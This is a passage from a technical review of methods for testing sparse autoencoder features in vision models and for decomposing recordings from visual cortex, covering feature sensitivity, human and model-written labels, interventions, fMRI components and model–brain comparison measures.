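Testing a feature on pictures that almost match its name can help show what it means. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP feature that responds to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a feature that was active on the same Brazilian pictures. Those pictures alone would have suggested a Brazil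 feature, but the feature's top images in ImageNet were lamps, so they rejected it. They conclude that DINOv2 has no comparable country features, but they searched only one dictionary, and a different random seed might have produced other features.

### Measuring sensitivity

To measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers need inputs that ought to activate it. If they choose the inputs by the feature's name and a dog fails to activate the "dog" feature, either the feature misses some dogs or the name is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity in language models by using example passages instead of names. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of those activated the feature.

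In a dictionary of about a million atoms, 1,347 of the tested features had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to half the new passages or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83 per cent of further real examples.

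The 82 features with poor sensitivity are only 6 per cent of the high-scoring ones. But Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 79 per cent of the features sampled from the largest dictionaries. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 atoms to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Matryoshka autoencoders showed a similar decline, even though their nested groups should reduce absorption. Researchers could adapt the method to vision with an image generator, but people would again have to check that the generated pictures resembled the real ones.

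### Asking people to predict a feature

If the top images explain a feature, people should be able to use them to predict its behaviour. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed people one set of images that strongly activated a feature and another that barely did, and asked which of two new images would also activate it strongly. They found that natural images explain the activations of convolutional networks better than the best synthetic images made for that purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the task that year, asking people to predict how a change to an image, such as covering one region, would affect the feature's activation.

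Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, point out that the choice between two images can be too easy. If the examples all show dogs, and the new images are a dog and a car, people can answer correctly without knowing whether the feature detects dogs, fur or ears. They therefore showed participants a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, with heatmaps marking where it appears in each photograph. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a single new photograph.

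The score depends on how the clicked place ranks among all the pixels in the new image's heatmap. A place of average importance scores 50 per cent, which counts as chance, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that 80 per cent of the clicks were right. The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and chose the three SAE features that contributed most to the model's classification of it, which gave 1,677 trials per model.

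Colin, Oliver and Serre's *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* is a larger study with the same task. It compared six transformers using responses from 228 people. The last column shows how often each model's choice of the odd one out among three objects matched people's choices. Guessing would match 33 per cent of the time.

| Model | What it learned from | Interpretability | Agreement on the odd one out |
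|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3% | 47.5% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 80% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71% | 41.9% |

Colin and colleagues conclude that self-supervised and foundation models, meaning the four that learned without class labels, are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. The difference was statistically significant, but much of it came from ViT-B, since ViT-S scored within one point of DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also have helped the supervised models, because all the features came from those that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet categories, the task the supervised models had learned.

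Interpretability was correlated with agreement on the odd one out (r = 0.84, p = 0.04), but not with classification accuracy or agreement on much finer similarity judgements. The p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence because the study tested three correlations on only six models. The models all scored between 83.5 and 87.8 per cent on the finer judgements, so the study had little chance of detecting a correlation there.

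The smaller study, which analysed responses from 119 people, included a version of DINOv2 with extra training on people's fine-grained similarity judgements. This training raised the median interpretability score from 71.2 to 86.8 per cent, but classification accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent. The new features also covered smaller parts of the image and looked less rich. Part of the gain may therefore come from features being easier to locate in the image rather than easier to understand.

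The clicking task has two further limits. Participants know that the feature is somewhere in the picture, so the task doesn't test whether they can tell when it is absent. They can also click on the right place, such as a bird's tail, every time without knowing whether the feature responds to the tail's colour, its shape or the way the bird is holding it.

Experiments like these are too slow for dictionaries with thousands of atoms, so researchers also use automated interpretability indices. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark from a large user study to keep its evaluation of single-meaning features in line with human perception.

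### Labels written by a model

A vision-language model can write a label from a feature's top images in seconds. To test it, researchers can give a model the label and two new images, and ask which image activates the feature more. Gu and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and compared written labels with other kinds of evidence. To make the task hard, they chose pairs of images with similar overall activation vectors but very different activations of the feature, so a vague label such as "bird" wouldn't help.

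The table gives the percentage of correct choices for features of DINOv3. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The bottom images have low activation, and the edited images show what happens when the researchers turn the feature down or up.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
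| Top and edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top, bottom and edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The labels did much better on ImageNet, which has varied categories, than on collections of only birds or only cars. The same model wrote the labels and made the choices, and it did better when given the images themselves, so it lost some information when it put the images into words. Bottom images helped more than edited ones. They show the model what doesn't activate the feature, which top images can't do.

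Even with all the evidence, the model chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. The benchmark left out features that were active on more than 0.1 per cent of images or often active on backgrounds, so these results apply to rare features of foreground objects. Its difficult pairs also make the labels look worse than they would on randomly chosen images.

Labels can be too broad as well as wrong. Tian and colleagues found that adding automated descriptions of a feature to their requests for new passages made the passages less likely to activate it. They blamed descriptions that were sometimes too general and imprecise. In vision, a label such as "bird with pale feathers" may fit all the images that activate a feature most strongly, even though the feature responds only to a white tail.

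### Changing a feature inside the model

All the tests so far compare a feature with images or text, and none shows that the network uses it. For that, researchers change the feature's coefficient and let the network continue its computation. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector x as a code z, change one or more coefficients to get a new code z′, and reconstruct the activation from it. They then add back whatever the original reconstruction had missed. With D as the dictionary and c as the decoder's offset, the edited activation is

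x′ = (Dz′ + c) + (x − Dz − c) = x + D(z′ − z)

Changing only one coefficient, by δ, moves the activation by δ times the corresponding atom. A negative δ suppresses the feature and a positive δ strengthens it. If the reconstruction error is not added back, the output could change even if the feature is left unchanged.

Stevens and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 atoms on the second-to-last layers of CLIP and DINOv2. For CLIP, they added a linear classifier that identified 200 bird species with 79.9 per cent accuracy. For DINOv2, they trained a linear readout to label each patch of a scene. They then suppressed individual features and compared the outputs.

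| Model | Suppressed feature | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| CLIP | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| CLIP | Black "necklace" | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| CLIP | Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| DINOv2 | Sand | Sand | Ground and water |
| DINOv2 | Bed | Bed | Pillow and table |

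These changes make sense. The gray kingbird, for example, resembles the tropical kingbird but has a gray chest instead of a yellow one. In the scenes, the researchers suppressed the feature in every patch, and the labels of unrelated objects hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the features work independently. This evidence is weaker if suppression only sets the coefficient to zero, because it would already be at or near zero in most of those patches.

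The examples came from manual exploration, and the paper gives no success rate, average effect or comparison with suppressing other features. It therefore shows that some edits work as expected, but not how often.

Sharma ran a more controlled test on the aircraft classifier, using eight hand-picked features and the 50 patches that activated each one most. Sharma blurred the image at the feature's location in one experiment and set the feature's coefficient to zero in the other. The controls were blurring a random location and zeroing a random feature's coefficient. The table's scores are the classifier's raw outputs for the correct aircraft family.

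| Change | Fall in score | Fall in score, random control | Predictions changed | Predictions changed, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3 × 3 block of patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

Blurring shows that the classifier relies on something in that part of the picture, but not necessarily on this feature, since blurring also destroys everything else there. When Sharma suppressed only the feature, the score barely changed and the predictions stayed the same. Sharma suggests that the evidence for each aircraft is spread over several features and positions. For example, suppressing an atom for a 737's landing gear might have little effect if other atoms still represent its engines and nose.

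Suppressing a randomly chosen feature is also a weaker control than it seems. Most features in a sparse code are already at zero, so suppressing one usually changes nothing. A fairer control would suppress another feature that is active at the same strength, or move the activation by the same distance in a different direction.

Gu and colleagues made a comparison of the second kind for features of DINOv3's summary token. They combined the patch atoms behind each summary feature into one direction and edited the patches along it. They compared this with an edit of the same overall size along the raw gradient, the direction that raises the summary feature fastest for a very small change. As the edits grew stronger, the gradient soon wrecked the image decoded from the edited activations and stopped raising the summary feature. The combined atoms worked over a much wider range of strengths. With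 more than 32 atoms, they also changed the intended feature more, relative to other summary features, than the gradient did. This is good evidence that the dictionary contains useful directions, although it concerns groups of atoms rather than single ones.

### What an intervention leaves open

If suppressing a feature reliably changes the output, and suitable controls don't, then that direction in activation space affects what the model does, but the feature's name can still be wrong. Stevens and colleagues call one feature "blue feathers", and suppressing it changes the model's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker. Blue jays also have a crest, and Clark's nutcrackers have neither a crest nor blue feathers, so the change would make as much sense if the feature responded partly to crests.

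Even if changing an atom's coefficient changes the network's output, this doesn't prove that the network treats the atom as a separate unit. Suppose the network represents blue along (1, 0) and a crest along (0, 1), and the classifier uses only blue to recognise a jay. Reducing the coefficient of an atom at (0.71, 0.71) by 1 lowers the jay score by 0.71. This seems to confirm the name "blue feathers", although the atom mixes blue and crests equally. Any atom that overlaps with the direction the classifier uses will affect the score.

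To show visually what a patch feature represents, Gu and colleagues multiplied its coefficient by a chosen factor, passed the edited activations through DINOv3's last layer, and used a separate decoder to turn the result into an image. One feature's top and bottom images suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the tail's pose, its prominence or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the feature's coefficient, the tail became whiter, which favours colour over the other explanations.

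The decoder learned from ordinary pictures, so the decoded images may include details that usually accompany the edited property but were not part of the edit. For single patch features, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4 per cent of cases, compared with 87.0 per cent for summary features edited through groups of patch atoms. Adding the edited images to the top and bottom images changed accuracy on DINOv3 by between −0.7 and +1.8 percentage points (see the table of labelling results).

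Better evidence for a feature's name comes from testing predictions that competing names don't share. If the feature in the blue jay detects blue feathers rather than crests, suppressing it should affect the classification of blue birds without crests but not of grey birds with crests. The same reasoning applies to real neurons, which researchers can test with images chosen or synthesised to activate them.

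## Decomposing recordings from visual cortex

Researchers can decompose brain recordings with the same methods, using measured responses in place of a model's activations. Each photograph gives one vector, with an entry for every neuron or voxel, and an atom is a pattern of responses across them. Recordings are harder to decompose, partly because a neuron's response to the same photograph varies between viewings, while a vision model's activations stay the same. There are also far fewer images. Gorton trained on 5 billion vectors from InceptionV1, while each participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) saw at most 10,000 photographs.

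In 2023, Klindt and colleagues argued for superposition in the brain by testing whether combinations of neurons are easier to interpret than single neurons. They ran the test first on a vision model and then on three sets of recordings from visual cortex.

### An automatic measure of interpretability

Their interpretability index measures how alike a direction's top images are. For a direction u, it takes the five images in the dataset that activate u most, x₁ to x₅, and averages the similarity over all pairs:

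II(u) = mean of sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Five photographs of horses give a high index, and three of horses with two of cars give a lower one. The main similarity measure, LPIPS, passes two images through a trained network such as AlexNet and compares their activations at several layers. Klindt and colleagues also compared images by average colour and by whether they had the same label.

To check LPIPS against human judgement, Klindt and colleagues used results that Roland Zimmermann and colleagues had collected with Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people choose which of two new images strongly activates a neuron. The automatic version picks the new image that most resembles any of the neuron's nine most activating images. Its success at predicting people's choices was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The AUC reached 0.71 in early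 layers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and was lower in later layers.

This agreement is moderate and covers only single neurons in models. Nobody rated the combinations of neurons or any of the cortical features, so the claim that these are more interpretable depends on the measure working equally well for them. LPIPS also uses a vision model's features, so it favours cortical directions whose top images produce similar activations in such a model.

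### Clusters against single neurons in a vision model

Klindt and colleagues applied the index to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They averaged the activation of each of the layer's 256 neurons over the whole image. They then looked for better directions with PCA, ICA, NMF, an SAE and K-means, which groups images with similar activation vectors and uses the centre of each group as a direction.

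K-means directions did best, with an average index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary). The SAE beat the single neurons. Using 128, 256 or 512 groups made little difference. K-means directions also beat neurons when the automatic task used images with less extreme activations, so their advantage wasn't limited to the top five images. The advantage was largest for colour and smaller for labels.

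The SAE may have been at a disadvantage because it trained on only 50,000 vectors, one per image, and because averaging over positions makes the code less sparse. K-means assigns each image to only one group, so its success doesn't show that the activations are sums of several features, as superposition requires.

The gap between clusters and neurons also appeared in a network with random weights. Training changed only what the images had in common. Colour was the best guide to activations in the untrained network, and labels became a better guide after training. As Heap and colleagues found with language models, a random network can pass on structure already in its input. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned features in superposition.

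### The same test in visual cortex

Klindt and colleagues repeated the analysis on these recordings:

| Recording | Units | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque IT | 449 sites | 1,379 (447 faces and 932 other objects) |
| Macaque face area AM, part of IT | 159 neurons | 2,100 faces |
| Human visual cortex (NSD) | fMRI voxels in eight people | 9,000 to 10,000 per person |

In all three, the clusters were more interpretable than the single units. The difference in the IT recordings was at least as large as in ResNet-50, and individual clusters corresponded to faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. In the NSD, clusters were more interpretable than voxels in every area of the first participant's visual cortex. Early areas tended to gain more on the colour measure and later areas on the label measure, as expected from the order of the ventral stream.

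Clusters also transferred better than voxels between people and between scanning sessions. To transfer a cluster to another person, Klindt and colleagues took the images assigned to it in the first person and averaged the second person's responses to them. For a voxel, they looked for the best match among the second person's voxels. This comparison favours clusters, because the researchers constructed a counterpart for each cluster but not for each voxel.

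### Single neurons and separate factors

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) had earlier drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 159 face-area neurons. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, they argued that single neurons encode separate factors such as age or the presence of a smile. They trained a β-VAE, an autoencoder that compresses each face into the values of a few units, with an extra penalty, weighted by β, that pushes those values to vary independently. If this works, the units are disentangled, meaning that changing one changes one property of the reconstructed face.

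The β-VAE found 11 such units, far fewer than the atoms in a sparse dictionary. People agreed only moderately on what the units meant. On average, 32 per cent of 300 raters chose the same label for a unit from 17 options, compared with 12 per cent expected by chance.

Higgins and colleagues then predicted each neuron's firing rate from all the model's units, using a penalty that removes unhelpful ones. Their alignment score is high if a single unit has most of the regression weight. The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative, including a deep classifier, PCA, ICA and a hand-built model of face perception. To estimate the highest score a model could reach, they replaced the model's units with small subsets of the recorded neurons, and found no reliable difference from the β-VAE's score. The score fell sharply when they replaced the recorded neurons with linear mixtures of them.

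The drop suggests that the neurons' own axes are better than arbitrary ones. However, Klindt and colleagues compared neurons and clusters with 400 β-VAEs from the earlier study, and the clusters tended to match the models' units better than single neurons did. The two results are compatible, because single neurons could be better than the arbitrary mixtures Higgins and colleagues used but worse than the combinations K-means fits to the data.

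Researchers have also described face cells without assuming that each one encodes a nameable factor. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* models a cell's response as r = c·f + c₀, where f lists features of a face's shape and appearance, c holds the cell's weights, which define its preferred axis, and c₀ is a constant. A cell with one large weight would fit Higgins and colleagues' account, but the same equation can describe a cell that mixes many features.

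Soulos and Isik (2024) applied disentangled models to human fMRI in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*. Raters could interpret most of the model's units, and the units predicted the fMRI responses well. But this result is closer to weak alignment, because the prediction used all the units together.

### Does the gap show superposition?

Klindt and colleagues think their cortical results suggest that the brain might use superposition. But combining neurons can also make a feature look clearer by removing noise. The following calculation isn't in their paper.

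Suppose ten neurons all detect faces, and each has a reliability of 0.3, meaning that 30 per cent of the variance in its measured responses comes from the image and the rest is noise. If the noise is independent, the average of n neurons with reliability r has a reliability of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For these ten neurons, that is 3/3.7, or 0.81. The average detects the same feature as each neuron, but the measurements look much better:

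| | One neuron | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two showings of the same images | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Expected true response to an image measured at 3 standard deviations above the mean | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Highest possible correlation with a noiseless model unit | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Pooling could therefore produce all the advantages that clusters showed in the cortex. A cluster's top images would look more alike because fewer would be there by chance, its responses would correlate better between sessions, and it would match the units of a β-VAE more closely. But ten neurons sharing one feature is the opposite of superposition, in which features outnumber neurons.

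Shared noise would reduce the benefit. If the noise in any two neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the average of ten neurons would have a reliability of 0.69. The assumption that neurons share tuning is realistic for the face area. Higgins and colleagues found that small subsets of neurons did not align perfectly with the whole population, and concluded that many neurons had similar preferences.

Klindt and colleagues don't report two possible controls for response noise. One would compare each cluster with an equally reliable average of similarly tuned neurons. The other would use fewer presentations of each image to see whether the gap grows with the noise. Instead, they tested robustness by adding noise to the images they gave to a vision model. In ResNet-50, which has no response noise, clusters still outperform neurons. A gap can therefore arise without response noise, but this doesn't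 show how much of the cortical gap such noise explains.

Combining features can also raise the index without any noise. Suppose one neuron detects red things and another detects round things. The first neuron's top images might be a bus, a rose and a brick wall, and the second's a clock, a plate and a football. The images that activate both neurons might be tomatoes, cherries and red balls, which look more alike than the images in either of the other sets. The combination would therefore score higher on the index, although each neuron encodes one feature and their directions are at right angles. K-means tends to find such combinations because it groups images by their activity across all the neurons.

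A neuron's tuning can also change during a response. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face cells' preferred axes for faces initially matched their preferred axes for other objects, but the axes for faces switched about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the two were then uncorrelated. If researchers average a cell's firing over a period that includes the switch, the cell may appear to mix unrelated features when it uses different codes at different times. This could affect the results from the 449 IT sites, since about a third of the images used were faces and the rest were objects.

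The cortical results are therefore consistent with superposition, but also with redundant neurons, combinations of separately encoded features, and tuning that changes over time. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Separating populations that share voxels

With fMRI, combinations of voxels can be easier to interpret than single voxels even if every neuron responds to only one kind of thing. Suppose that 70 per cent of the neurons in one voxel respond to faces and 30 per cent to food, while in another voxel 40 per cent respond to faces and 60 per cent to food. A face then produces the activity (0.7, 0.4) and a plate of food produces (0.3, 0.6). These directions have a cosine of 0.83, so they overlap heavily even though no neuron responds to both. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that voxels already combine neurons. Their NSD results are therefore much weaker evidence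 of superposition than their electrode recordings.

In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) tried to separate the populations of neurons that share voxels. They arranged each person's NSD responses in a matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel in the higher ventral stream. They then used a form of NMF to split the matrix into components, each with a response to every image and a weight in every voxel. They chose NMF because a voxel can't contain a negative share of a population. The algorithm had no information about what the images showed or where the voxels were.

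They analysed four people first, preregistered their methods and hypotheses, and then repeated the analysis on the other four. Each person had about 20 components, five of which were consistent across people. The five from the first group accounted for about half of the repeatable variance in the second group's reliable voxels. Four of them responded most to scenes, faces, text and bodies, as expected from earlier studies of the ventral stream. The fifth responded to food, which was unexpected.

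Photographs of food often have warm colours, curved shapes and rich textures. After Khosla and colleagues removed the effects of these features, the component's response still had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings of how prominent the food was in each image. The component responded more to food in cool colours than to other things in warm colours, and more to food than to images of other things that produced similar activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Colour had a small additional effect on the response.

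Khosla and colleagues also tested whether the choice of photographs had created the component. They found it in another fMRI dataset, but not in the early layers of a vision model given the same photographs, or in the dorsal and lateral visual streams. They then selected equal numbers of photographs from nine categories, including clocks, giraffes and aeroplanes. They found components for faces and food but not for the other seven categories, so a category can be common in the photographs without getting its own component.

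The food component had a correlation of 0.53 with the food ratings, compared with 0.41 for the average of the 1 per cent of voxels with the highest weights on it. For faces, the component and the top voxels did equally well. Khosla and colleagues conclude that food-selective neurons share voxels with other populations more than face-selective neurons do. Noise is a less likely explanation for the food result than it was for the clusters, because averaging 65 to 96 voxels (the top 1 per cent) removes much of the independent noise, though nearby voxels share some noise.

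### Sparse autoencoders on human fMRI

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) searched the NSD for much finer features. It divided each person's visual cortex into 19 regions and decomposed the recordings from each region with PCA, NMF, ICA and ReLU autoencoders.

They automated the naming of patterns. A vision-language model captioned the top images for some of the patterns, and a language model proposed concepts that the captions shared, producing a list of about 1,300. A vision-language model then checked which concepts each photograph showed. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its top 0.2 per cent of images that show the concept, multiplied by up to 2 if the concept is rare. The table gives the number of concepts for which at least one pattern scored above 0.5, averaged across people. The last column also includes responses predicted by a model.

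| Method | Measured fMRI only | With predicted fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| SAE | 104 | 219 |
| SAE and ICA together | 105 | 250 |

With measured data alone, the SAEs matched far more concepts than any other single method, but only 8 per cent of the list. They found patterns for surfing, tooth brushing and hands in the extrastriate body area (EBA), a region that responds to bodies. They matched far fewer concepts in early visual areas. A single SAE, trained with predicted data as well, matched 14.5 per cent of the concepts in the EBA but only 0.6 per cent in V1. V1 may still have sparse features that the list misses, because everyday words include few names for edges at particular angles and positions.

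The individual scores are less precise than the totals suggest. Half of each person's photographs were used to choose the best pattern for each concept, and the other half to score it. The top 0.2 per cent of 5,000 photographs is ten, so a rare concept can pass with only three of those ten.

The SAEs also had more chances to match a concept. The final results combine four dictionaries that together have nine atoms per voxel, while the voxel baseline has two patterns per voxel, one for high responses and one for low. Scoring on separate photographs protects against chance matches, but a method with more patterns can still cover more concepts.

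Wasserman and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes. With the strongest sparsity penalty, a dictionary with half as many atoms as voxels matched 22.0 per cent of the concepts, and one with four times as many atoms as voxels matched 25.0 per cent. Without a penalty, the figures were 12.1 and 18.2 per cent. These scores are probably all somewhat high, because they come from the photographs used to choose the patterns. Still, sparsity made more difference than an eightfold increase in the number of atoms, so the larger number of patterns probably explains only part of the SAEs' advantage.

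Many of the patterns match the same concepts. For the first participant, the four SAEs trained on measured data produced 30,005 patterns with a score above 0.5 after near-duplicates were removed, but these matched only 82 concepts. Wasserman and colleagues also report that combining SAE runs with different random seeds raised the share of concepts matched by 0.7 percentage points. They do not report how many individual atoms recurred between runs, a check that dictionaries trained on vision models often fail.

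### The effect of predicted responses

To get more data, Wasserman and colleagues used an encoder, a model that predicts a person's fMRI response to a photograph. They used it to predict responses to about 120,000 photographs that no participant had seen. Adding these predictions roughly doubled the number of concepts that SAEs matched, and ICA then matched nearly as many. Much of the SAEs' advantage over ICA therefore seems to depend on having few, noisy measurements.

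Wasserman and colleagues state that they evaluate all interpretations on measured fMRI, but their final score averages one score for measured responses and one for predicted responses. A pattern that scores 0.2 on measured responses and 0.9 on predicted ones would therefore count as matching the concept.

They also report the first participant's results separately for the two kinds of data. The table shows the percentage of concepts matched. Every method except the voxel baseline was trained on both kinds of data.

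| Method | Scored on measured fMRI only | Scored on measured and predicted fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| ICA | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| SAE | 8.2% | 17.4% |
| SAE and ICA together | 9.8% | 21.5% |

On measured responses alone, the percentages fall by roughly half and ICA does slightly better than the SAEs. Such small differences may not mean much, because even the voxel baseline, which involves no training, matched 3.8 per cent here and 2.9 per cent in the same person's main results for measured data. However, the predicted responses did improve the ICA patterns. When ICA trained only on measured responses, it matched 0.8 per cent of this person's concepts, compared with 10.0 per cent in the table.

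Predicted responses contain only what the encoder can compute from an image, so an atom learned from them may partly describe the encoder instead of the cortex. If that atom matched one from a vision model, some of the agreement could be between two artificial networks. Atoms learned from measured responses would be better for matching a model's features to voxels.

Khosla and colleagues used an encoder more safely, building it only after they had found the food component in measured data, as another test of the component's name. They used the encoder to predict the component's response to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet. The 1,000 photographs with the highest predicted responses all contained food, even when the photographs were converted to greyscale.

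### Agreement between people

Wasserman and colleagues compared the concepts they found in each region across the eight participants. To measure the overlap within a group, they divided the number of concepts that everyone shared by the number found in at least one person. In the EBA, the overlap averaged 0.84 for pairs and was 0.61 for all eight people. In the retrosplenial cortex, which responds to scenes, the corresponding values were 0.67 and 0.35.

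Overlap can be high because some concepts appear in many regions. To allow for this, Wasserman and colleagues recalculated the overlap after assigning a random region to each person. The real overlap was significantly higher than this baseline in only two of nine regions for pairs of people, but in six for all eight people together, so the results show some regional organisation that people share.

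Two people can share a concept without sharing an atom. Each could have an atom whose top images show surfing, but one person's might also respond to skateboarding and the other's to the sea. When Wasserman and colleagues matched SAE atoms by their top images instead of their names, the overlap was modest, though higher between regions with similar functions.

### A decoder of mouse recordings

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) applied an SAE to a transformer that processes calcium recordings from mouse visual cortex, rather than directly to the neurons' activity. The transformer, POYO+, was trained on recordings from 256 mice to decode what each mouse saw and did. The SAE, a TopK autoencoder with 192 atoms, decomposed the 64-dimensional vectors that the transformer's final step turns into predictions.

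The main tests used recordings from V1 in mice watching striped patterns drift in eight directions at five temporal frequencies. POYO+ identified the direction and the frequency correctly about 45 per cent of the time, and adding the SAE reduced this to just over 40 per cent. The median atom was active for 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90 per cent for the transformer's original units. Suppressing the atoms tuned to one direction mainly impaired decoding of that direction.

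Some atoms carried information about which of two types of inhibitory neuron the recording came from. Suppressing the atoms associated with one type, SST neurons, reduced the accuracy of identifying SST neurons from 73 to 56 per cent without affecting the other type. Freeman and colleagues think some accuracy remained because other atoms mixed information about both types.

These results show that an SAE can make a decoder easier to inspect, but they are weak evidence about how the mouse brain represents images. POYO+ had learned to identify the direction of the stripes, so we should expect some of its atoms to be tuned to direction, however individual neurons are tuned. Freeman and colleagues also calculated each atom's tuning from the decoder's predictions, which were often wrong, rather than from the patterns the mice saw. A direct test of sparse atoms in mouse cortex would decompose the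 neurons' responses themselves.

### From voxels back to neurons

An atom learned from voxels can show that part of the cortex distinguishes food from other things, and roughly where. But because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, even a very sparse code for voxels doesn't imply that few neurons are active. If ten atoms reconstruct a response across thousands of voxels, each active voxel could contain a few neurons firing strongly or many firing weakly.

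The location of a pattern is also hard to interpret. Wasserman and colleagues found that SAE patterns looked more compact on the cortex than ICA patterns, although neither method used the voxels' locations. This may be because neurons with similar tuning are close together, but neighbouring voxels also share some blood flow and measurement noise, which could make a pattern compact even if nearby neurons were tuned differently.

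Electrode recordings can test the selectivity suggested by a decomposition of voxel responses. Khosla and colleagues point to earlier work on auditory cortex, in which single voxels were only weakly selective for music but a component was strongly selective. Later recordings from inside the skull found clear selectivity for music at individual electrodes. Khosla and colleagues had no such recordings for the food component, so their study leaves open whether any single neuron in the human ventral stream responds only to food.

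## Testing whether models and brains share preferred axes

Finding a food component in the cortex and a food atom in a vision model would show that the two systems have the same kind of feature. To test whether individual units or atoms in one system have counterparts in the other, researchers need a measure whose score falls when the directions differ. The two most common ways of comparing models with brains, linear encoding and representational similarity analysis (RSA), can both give a perfect score to systems whose units respond to different things.

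### Encoding models and similarity analysis

Linear encoding predicts the response of each neuron or voxel from a weighted sum of a model's units. Researchers fit the weights on most of the photographs, then correlate the predicted and measured responses to the rest. A layer may have more units than there are photographs, so researchers usually use ridge regression, which keeps the weights small by penalizing the sum of their squares.

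RSA compares distances between photographs without fitting any weights. For every pair (499,500 pairs for a thousand photographs), the researcher calculates the distance between the model's two activation vectors and the distance between the brain's two responses, then correlates the two lists of distances. The score is high if photographs that are far apart in the model are also far apart in the brain.

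Suppose one unit responds to animals and another to outdoor scenes, and photographs with both, only one or the other, or neither are equally common. The units' responses minus their averages, a and b, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units with responses (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2.

| Photograph | Animal unit | Outdoor unit | First rotated unit | Second rotated unit |
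|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in a field | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Cat on a sofa | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Empty beach | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Empty kitchen | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The horse and the cat are still 2 apart after the rotation, and the horse and the kitchen are still 2.83 apart. No other distance changes either, so RSA gives a perfect score. Regression does too, because subtracting the second rotated unit from the first and multiplying by 0.71 recovers the animal unit. But each rotated unit correlates at only 0.71 with the unit it replaced. The first now responds most to animals outdoors, and the second to outdoor scenes without animals. In a layer of 100 such units, a random rotation would typically leave a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, between a new unit and any one of the originals, but RSA and regression would still give perfect scores.

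Many studies define the distance in RSA as 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. A rotation can change this distance slightly, because the correlation subtracts each photograph's average over the units. Since this change depends on that average, it isn't a useful test of whether the units match.

RSA can also miss a real match because, as Yamins and Nayebi point out, it is sensitive to how many copies of each unit a system has. If a brain had the animal unit and three copies of the outdoor unit, the distance between the horse and the cat would rise from 2 to 3.46, while the distance between the horse and the beach would stay at 2. Every unit would still have an exact counterpart. An electrode array placed among many similar neurons would have the same effect, even if the whole population matched the model.

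### Matching individual units

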